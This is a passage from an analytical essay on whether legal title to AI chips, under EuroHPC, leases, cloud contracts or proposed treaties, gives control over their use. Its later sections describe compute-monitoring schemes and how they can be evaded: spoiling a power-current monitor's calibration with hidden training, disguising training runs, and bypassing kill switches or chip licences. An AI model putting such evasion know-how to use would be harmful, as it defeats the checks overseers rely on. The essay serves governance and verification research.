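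If JUPITER ran nonstop for a year, it would provide about 210 million accelerator-hours, and the Union's half would be 105 million. Meta reported using about 31 million accelerator-hours, on a somewhat older chip, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. The Union could therefore in theory train about three such models a year on its share, though it divides the time among many research projects. It may sell at most a fifth of its share, or 21 million hours, for commercial use.

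EuroHPC has title to all 24,000 accelerators, but Jülich's staff install the software, run the job queue and hold the passwords. Germany allocates its half of the computing time. EuroHPC cannot transfer title to Jülich before about 2030, and under the current regulation EuroHPC will cease to exist at the end of 2033.

### Who can stop a job

EuroHPC's influence is greatest before a job starts. The Governing Board sets the conditions for access to the Union's share, and independent reviewers normally assess the applications. On AI-optimised machines, the 2024 amendment allows only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values. This restricts what the work can be for, which Euratom's supply rules mostly avoid doing. The amendment ties the restriction to the article on the Union's share, so it is doubtful whether it binds a government allocating its own computing hours.

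The host's administrators can cancel a running job with a command. The regulation gives EuroHPC no express power to do the same. EuroHPC would have to ask the host to cancel the job, relying on the access conditions or the hosting agreement, and take the dispute to the Court of Justice if the host refused. Individual hosting agreements may well give EuroHPC more power than this, but it would still depend on the host to carry out its instructions.

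EuroHPC also learns about use rather late. By 31 January each year, the host must send it an audit report and data on machine time for the previous year. These records could show that a project had used more hours than it was entitled to, but they are much less likely to show that it had trained a different model from the one in its application.

The strongest power over the machines is in Article 17(9). If the Union asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for emergencies, or for cases that the Union considers essential to its security and defence. The article does not specify whether other users' jobs must stop to make room, but the power would have little effect on a full machine if they did not. It is a power to add work rather than forbid it, though adding work to a busy machine also keeps some other work from running.

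Limits on a computer's use can change without a change of owner. Until January 2026, the regulation required the use of EuroHPC's supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications". The 2026 amendment dropped those words from the article, and EuroHPC still owned the same computers afterward.

### Buying time in a gigafactory

The Union may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding part for at least five years, or it may commit the same amount to buying machine time. The participating governments must at least match the Union's contribution, and the consortium pays for everything else, including all the running costs.

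Suppose a gigafactory has 100,000 accelerators and the Union pays the full 17 per cent. EuroHPC has title to equipment worth about 17,000 accelerators if the Union chooses to own, and to nothing if it chooses to buy time. Either way, the Union gets machine time in proportion to its money, about 17 per cent.

Owning the equipment differs from buying time on it mainly when the arrangement ends or goes wrong. If EuroHPC owned equipment that was still worth €50 million when title passed to the consortium, the Union would receive €50 million of additional machine time. Under a contract to buy time, it would have no remaining equipment value to convert. If the consortium went bankrupt, EuroHPC could argue that its accelerators did not belong to the creditors, whereas a buyer that had paid in advance might have to claim alongside them, much as the Brazilian uranium company feared it would.

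Title might also affect the emergency power in Article 17(9), which applies to "EuroHPC supercomputers". The 2024 amendment defines these as computers that EuroHPC owns or co-owns. A gigafactory could arguably meet that definition if EuroHPC partly owned it, but not if EuroHPC only bought time on it. The practical effect may be small, because the 2026 amendment separately lets the Governing Board set rules for using the Union's hours in a gigafactory for security purposes.

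In the first call for bids, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the consortia will establish and operate the sites, and public bodies will buy access to them. The later of the two extended deadlines for bids is 4 February 2027. Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The plan is for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 accelerators and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

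The public side can still keep some control when it buys computing time. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the governments that contribute. This body must approve in advance any access agreement with a foreign customer that raises security concerns, any change of ultimate ownership, any move of critical assets out of the Union, and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. A car lease reserves similar powers to the car's owner, but the public side has these powers whether or not it owns any of the equipment.

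The body's powers do not extend to daily operation, because the regulation leaves "management and operational autonomy" to the consortium. The body can block a contract with a customer from outside the Union if that customer worries it. It has no express power to stop a worrying job or to review the work of a customer inside the Union.

The tender also requires capacity to be split equally between training models and running them, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relayed another outlet's interviews with companies. Some of those companies objected that current demand was closer to 30 per cent training and 70 per cent running, and doubted that many firms would rent machines to train their own models. If they are right, the public side may have considerable bargaining power, because bidders would need its guaranteed purchases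 more than they had expected.

### Chips on lease

Private financing companies own AI chips to earn rent. In January 2026 the American investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The money went towards a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. The fund leases the equipment to a subsidiary of xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models. Nvidia is among the fund's investors, so it has a stake in the owner of chips it sold.

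The lease is "triple-net", meaning xAI's subsidiary pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes as well as rent. The fund holds title to the chips, while xAI possesses them and decides what they are used for.

Apollo announced the financing but not the clauses on default, relocation or misuse, so the best guide is general law and the usual practice in equipment leasing. Nearly every American state has adopted Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers leases of goods. If the lessee stops paying, the lessor can cancel the lease, take the goods back and claim its losses. It can repossess the goods without a court order, provided there is no breach of the peace. It can also make business equipment unusable without removing it, which could be attractive to a lessor with several thousand tonnes of servers in another company's building.

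A data centre has guards and locked doors, so the owner would probably need a court order to remove its chips if the lessee resisted. It would also need somewhere to put them, and few buildings have enough spare power and cooling. The owner would therefore be more likely to look for another tenant to run the chips at the same site, or to renegotiate the rent.

The lessee's bankruptcy would weaken the owner's position for a while. Under American law a bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors and lessors from repossessing property. The bankrupt company can keep using leased equipment while it decides whether to keep the lease, and in a reorganisation it must normally start paying rent again after 60 days. A court might also find that the lease was really a loan, for example if the lessee could buy the chips at the end for a token sum. The fund would then be a secured lender, and its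 title would count for much less.

The lease has to cover relocation. Equipment leases commonly forbid the lessee to move the equipment without the owner's written consent, partly so that the owner knows where to find it. If xAI broke such a clause, the fund could treat the move as a default. American export controls also restrict where advanced chips may go, regardless of who owns them, as Euratom's export rules do for natural uranium.

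Equipment leases also usually require lawful use, so the owner could in principle cancel the lease if the lessee used the chips for a crime. But the owner would first have to find out. It has no login to the machines, and inspecting the racks would show only that the equipment was present and in good condition. It has little financial reason to look, because training a dangerous model wears out a chip no faster than training a harmless one. A lease could require the lessee to report its workloads or forbid some of them, but investors who care about rent and resale value would gain little from asking for such a clause.

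### Cloud companies

A cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon runs the machines that its customers rent, so it can see how many accelerators each customer is using and for how long, how much data the customer stores, and how heavy the traffic between machines is. It also has the customer's name and payment details. Thousands of accelerators exchanging data at full speed for weeks are probably training a large model, while many machines answering short, unconnected requests are probably running one.

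The contents of the computation are harder to see. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' data except for limited purposes, such as keeping the service running. Some recent accelerators can also encrypt the data they are processing so that the company running the machine cannot read it. A very large customer may take over a whole building of machines and install its own software, so the provider can see little more than power and network readings.

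The provider can still switch the service off. If it decides that a customer has used the service in a way its terms forbid, it can close the account without going to court or entering anyone's premises. It can also refuse a request for more machines.

Microsoft used this power in September 2025. The Guardian and its partners had reported in August that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report by examining its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. It then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

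Microsoft's control depended on running the machines. A cloud company that leases its chips from a financing company can close an account in the same way, but the financing company that holds title to the chips cannot.

The case also shows the limits of this kind of control. Microsoft acted after journalists told it what the customer was doing, although it had the usage figures all along. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. Microsoft could refuse further use of its machines, but it could not control the copies.

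## Whether legal title to pooled compute would control its use

Because Microsoft ran the machines, it could cut off a customer regardless of who held title to the chips. Most plans for pooling AI compute under an international institution also focus on who would run the machines. They describe where the chips would go and who could approve a training run, but some don't specify who would own the hardware.

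### What the proposals provide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution permitted to train advanced AI models. The consortium would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member states would ban training runs of more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations everywhere else, and cloud companies would have to enforce the ban. The consortium might also offer a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely. The paper does not specify who would own the chips. It compares the consortium to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which controls access to its collider by having the machine in one place.

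The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty that deals with ownership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

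Private owners could keep their chips under this draft, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which would take away custody but not title. Euratom did the reverse with enriched uranium, leaving utilities with custody and giving the Community title. The draft has safeguards, like Chapter 7 of the Euratom Treaty, but no equivalent of Chapter 8, which covers property.

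The philosopher William MacAskill set out a third plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding countries would pay for the project, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. To stop the United States from taking over the data centres, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members. Two-thirds of the members would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

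The kill switches could matter more than the votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make those decisions alone. But if each founding member could use the switches without asking the others, New Zealand could stop the whole project.

MacAskill's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the models it develops, but does not specify who owns the hardware. This is surprising because he took Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as his template. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat as an organisation that governments founded to establish and own a satellite system. Under the first agreements in 1964, the participants jointly owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid, while an American company, Comsat, managed them.

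| Proposal | Title to the chips | Custody | Permission to run workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | The consortium, at one site | Only the consortium may train above the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | Private owners may keep it | Operators of declared facilities, with inspectors on site | Inspectors approve medium-sized runs; larger ones are illegal |
| Forethought | Not specified; the project owns the models | Project data centres, half of them in the United States | The project, whose approval members need for other runs above 10²⁷ operations |

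Two other proposals treat ownership as important. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute to catch up with the United States and China. It advises the partnership to minimise its use of compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. It accepts renting at first but argues that renting creates vulnerabilities over time. Foreign ownership and foreign location are separate risks, because a foreign owner can refuse to renew a contract and a foreign government can cut the power to data centres on its territory. *AI Multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, calls for infrastructure that its members would jointly own and govern.

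*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites EuroHPC, which pools public supercomputers, as evidence that such sharing already happens. It also argues that the organisations that command compute set the agenda for what gets built. That is probably right, but an organisation could command compute by owning the machines or by running them.

### The argument for ownership

The argument for making the institution the owner of pooled compute has three premises. The first is that an owner may exclude others from its property. The second is that whoever can exclude others from a machine decides what it is used for, because they can set the terms of access. The third is that the institution would keep that power if a treaty made it the owner.

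The first premise is true until the owner gives someone else a right to the property. For example, a leasing company cannot use its own car while the customer keeps paying the rent.

The second premise depends on how much the owner can see of what its chips are used for. Suppose the owner lets a laboratory use them to study proteins, and the laboratory trains a forbidden model instead. The owner has the right to exclude the laboratory, but can use that right only if it finds out. Exclusion therefore controls use well if the owner checks each job, but poorly if it gives the laboratory access and only reads a report a year later.

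Euratom is a counterexample to the third premise. Article 87 gives the holder an unlimited right of use, so the Community cannot stop a utility from using fuel that the Community owns, or add conditions later. A treaty can therefore create an owner with almost no say over how its property is used.

A compute treaty would not have to copy Article 87, but its drafters would be under pressure to include something like it. A company or government that contributed chips would want a guarantee that it could go on using them, and would expect payment without one. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. They suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to bring chips into monitored facilities, but the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.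 The Community paid nothing for its title because the utilities kept almost everything they had paid for. Governments could probably get title to existing chips cheaply if contributors kept the right to use them, but they would struggle to get control over use as cheaply.

A better version of the argument concerns uses that nobody foresees. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever a contract about it leaves open. No treaty could list every dangerous use of AI chips, so it would matter a great deal who decided about the unlisted ones. Under the Euratom Treaty the holder of the material decides, since an unlimited right of use covers uses the drafters never imagined. A compute treaty could instead list what operators may do and leave everything else to the institution.

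But a treaty could do that without changing who owns the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch chips off whenever the coalition's technical body decides it cannot verify their use. The body can also limit the chips' speed or the connections between them. The institution would decide unforeseen cases, and private companies would still own the hardware.

### What an owner would still gain

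Title would protect the institution against other people's creditors. In the dispute over Brazilian uranium, ownership was hard to establish, partly because one batch of enriched uranium is much like another. Chips are easier to tell apart because they have serial numbers. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a register of each cluster's location and chips, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days. An institution with a register like that could prove which chips it owned.

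Title would be less secure against an innocent buyer. If an owner entrusts movable goods to someone who sells them without permission, German and French law usually protect a buyer who had no reason to suspect this, and the former owner can only sue the seller. A public register would make it harder for buyers to claim they didn't know. The treaty could also provide that title survives any sale, as the Community's title to uranium does, though courts outside the member states might not apply that rule.

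Title could also extend to what the machines produce. The Community owns plutonium from the moment it forms in a reactor, and a treaty could similarly make the institution the owner of every model trained on its chips. This would constrain a company somewhat, because it could not easily sell access to a model openly if a court might stop it. It would constrain a spy or a hostile government with a copy of the weights much less. MacAskill's plan gives the project ownership of its models and also splits up the encrypted weights, and the split would matter more against theft.

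The third benefit is a claim against the host state. An international organisation's property is often immune from seizure. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, for example, protects UN property wherever it is and whoever holds it. If a host state took the chips anyway, the institution could demand them back or claim compensation.

Compensation would be a poor substitute for control. Suppose a cluster cost $3.1 billion and loses value evenly over five years, and the host takes it after two. The institution could claim about $1.9 billion. Tribunals often take years to decide such cases, and in the meantime the host could use the chips to train whatever it liked.

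### One cluster, three ways of owning it

The effect of title is easier to judge for a particular cluster. Suppose several states set up an institution and pay for 100,000 accelerators, each as fast as an H100, in one member state, the host. A private company operates them. Their treaty forbids training runs above a certain size.

How quickly the operator could break that rule depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, and about 117 days to reach MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ operations. A real cluster of that size would be somewhat less efficient, but would still take hours in one case and months in the other. With the lower threshold, the institution would have to prevent a run from starting, because an investigation could hardly finish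 in time.

**Title alone.** If the institution owned the chips and the operator had the same unlimited right of use that Article 87 gives a utility, the institution would have no right to see the job queue or cancel a run. The ban on large runs would still bind the operator, just as it would bind a company that owned its chips.

If the host seized the cluster, the institution could invoke its immunity and claim compensation. If the operator went bankrupt, title would give the institution only limited protection. The creditors could not sell the chips as the operator's property. But under a rule like Article 87, the right of use would belong to whoever properly possessed the chips, so the bankruptcy administrator could keep running them or pass them to another operator. If the treaty also copied Article 89, the institution would have to pay for any chips it took back. Title would adequately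 protect the institution only if the treaty reserved a power to end the operator's right of use on bankruptcy.

**Title with reserved machine time.** If the institution also has a fifth of the cluster's hours, it decides what runs in them, but the operator still has the other four-fifths. With 80,000 accelerators, the operator would need about three and a half hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 146 days to reach 10²⁷. The reservation would make a forbidden run take a quarter longer but would not prevent it.

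The institution could use its share of machine hours to check declared jobs, though. One method Scher and colleagues list is to rerun a job and compare the results. The institution could do this for a random sample of jobs if the operator had to hand over the code and data. In a seizure, the institution would lose its hours along with everything else. In a bankruptcy, a promise of future machine time would be an ordinary debt, and the institution would need its title to get anything more.

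Suppose the institution that holds title also takes custody, dismissing the operator and running the cluster itself. Its own staff then control the building, the passwords and the job queue, much as the staff of the MAGIC consortium would. They can review each job before it starts and cancel it once it is running. No operator has an unlimited right of use any more, so nobody outside the staff can start a forbidden run without deceiving them or getting their help.

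The host's police could still remove the institution's staff. With a few minutes' warning, the staff could delete the keys to the encrypted models, so the host would not get the models. But it would get 100,000 working accelerators and could load its own software on them. The institution would have no private operator that could go bankrupt, but its members might stop paying for electricity.

The institution would have nearly the same control over the chips' use if it leased them from a financing company and ran them itself, because it would still have custody of them. Title would secure its supply by removing the risk of losing the chips when the lease ended or if the financing company failed.

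### Checking a workload from outside

In the fourth arrangement, private companies rather than an international body own and run the cluster. The institution inspects it, and the chips themselves limit what anyone can do with them. For this to work, an inspector must first be able to tell what a chip is doing without controlling it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an approach in which inspectors record the pattern of chip activity that each permitted workload produces, and later check that the operator's chips match one of the approved patterns. One such workload might be answering users' questions with a particular model on 128 H100s, which produces much the same pattern whether the questions concern sports or cybersecurity. That protects customers' privacy, but it also means that inspectors could check what kind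 of computation was running and learn little about its purpose.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on a single Nvidia accelerator. He clamped a sensor around a power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, running a small language model or training one. He then fitted a statistical model only to readings from the work an operator would have declared (idling and running the language model, but not training) so that it would flag anything different.

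It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, such as running it in short bursts between users' requests or alongside them. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only about half an hour of that declared work involved running the model, so the rate of false alarms on a busy chip could be much higher.

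The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which the operator has an incentive to spoil. Kimpson mixed some training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold. About 90 seconds of training in roughly half an hour was enough to hide the hardest case completely. The monitor still raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have thought it was working. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with forbidden work that closely resembles the declared work.

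A monitor that learns from examples of training has a different weakness, because it can miss disguises that were not among those examples. Kimpson reports that two other studies in 2026 reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy this way, but that detection in one of them fell as low as 43 per cent against an unfamiliar disguise. His own recordings did not include that disguise, and his evasions did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government trying to hide a training run would adapt its evasions.

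Kimpson's test also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to look for suspicious activity on many chips at once. This is plausible because large training runs use many chips together, but Kimpson did not test it.

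An alarm would not prove a violation, because the operator may have made a mistake or run something harmless that it forgot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, like an unexplained gap between a fuel factory's books and its stock, which inspectors have to investigate.

Inspectors would also have other evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose cameras in data centres and reviews of building plans, both borrowed from the IAEA, to detect hidden rooms full of chips. They also warn that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. Legal title would not solve that problem either, since an institution that owned one cluster would have no claim on the others.

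### Chips that need permission to run

Inspectors who detect a forbidden run still have to stop it. Several researchers have proposed chips that work only while they have a valid licence from an outside authority. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, the licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting a national regulator or a treaty body set the quotas and issue the licences.

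A licence scheme would work better against a hostile host than a kill switch that relies on a signal. The host could defeat the kill switch by cutting the cable, because the chips would never receive the order to stop. Under a licence scheme, cutting the cable would prevent the chips from getting new licences, and they would stop when their current ones expired. Chips that went astray, as the uranium from Lingen did, would also stop working.

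The authority would have to choose how long each licence lasts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down honest users. If the host seized our cluster just after the chips had received three-day licences, it could perform about 2.6 per cent of a run of 10²⁷ operations, but it could complete about 25 runs of 10²⁴. To limit the host to one such run, the authority would have to renew every chip's licence about nine times a day, and any interruption of more than three hours would stop the cluster.

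Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement inside the chip largely theoretical. The most detailed design, by James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would shut off a piece of essential circuitry if its licence ran out. Another scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Chips take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes even longer. Scher and colleagues think robust mechanisms would need another two to five years of development, though they hope engineers could add them to existing chips within one or two years.

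A licence measures only the amount of computation, so the authority would still need inspectors to check whether the use was permitted before deciding whether to renew the licence.

**Limits without title.** If these methods worked, inspectors would detect a forbidden run in the privately owned cluster and the authority would refuse to renew its licences. A host that seized the chips could use them only until their licences ran out, unless it bypassed the security blocks. If the operator went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the chips, but the new owner would need the same licences. Scher and colleagues would also require the coalition to approve any transfer in advance. If the methods did not work, the institution's inspectors could only report a violation, and the host government might not act on the report.

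| Arrangement | Forbidden training run | Seizure by the host state | Operator's bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title alone | No control beyond the general ban | A claim for return or compensation; the host can use the chips | Creditors cannot sell the institution's title, but the right of use may pass to another operator |
| Title with a fifth of machine time | The run takes a quarter longer; the institution can recheck declared jobs if it gets the code and data | The same claim, and the reserved hours stop | The same protection for the chips; the promised hours become an ordinary debt |
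| Title with custody | Staff can refuse or cancel the job | Staff can destroy the keys to the models, but the host can reuse the chips | No private operator; the members might stop paying |
| No title, with inspection and licensed chips | Detection, then refusal of new licences, if the technology works | The chips stop when their licences expire, if the host cannot bypass them | Creditors can sell the chips, but the buyer needs licences |

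### Who holds the licence keys

If chips needed licences to run, the people who issued the licences would have the power that title was meant to give an owner. They could exclude anyone from using the machines, wherever the machines were and whoever owned them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys. If six of MacAskill's nine founding members had to sign, any four could stop the cluster by refusing. A thief who stole enough keys could license every chip indefinitely, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never run again.

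A private company that owned $3.1 billion of chips would bear that loss, and would also lose money whenever the authority refused a licence. It would presumably demand compensation or sue the authority. An institution that owned the chips could switch them off without owing an outside owner anything, so it might stop a doubtful training run sooner. That is a better reason to give it title than the idea that title would let it control the chips.
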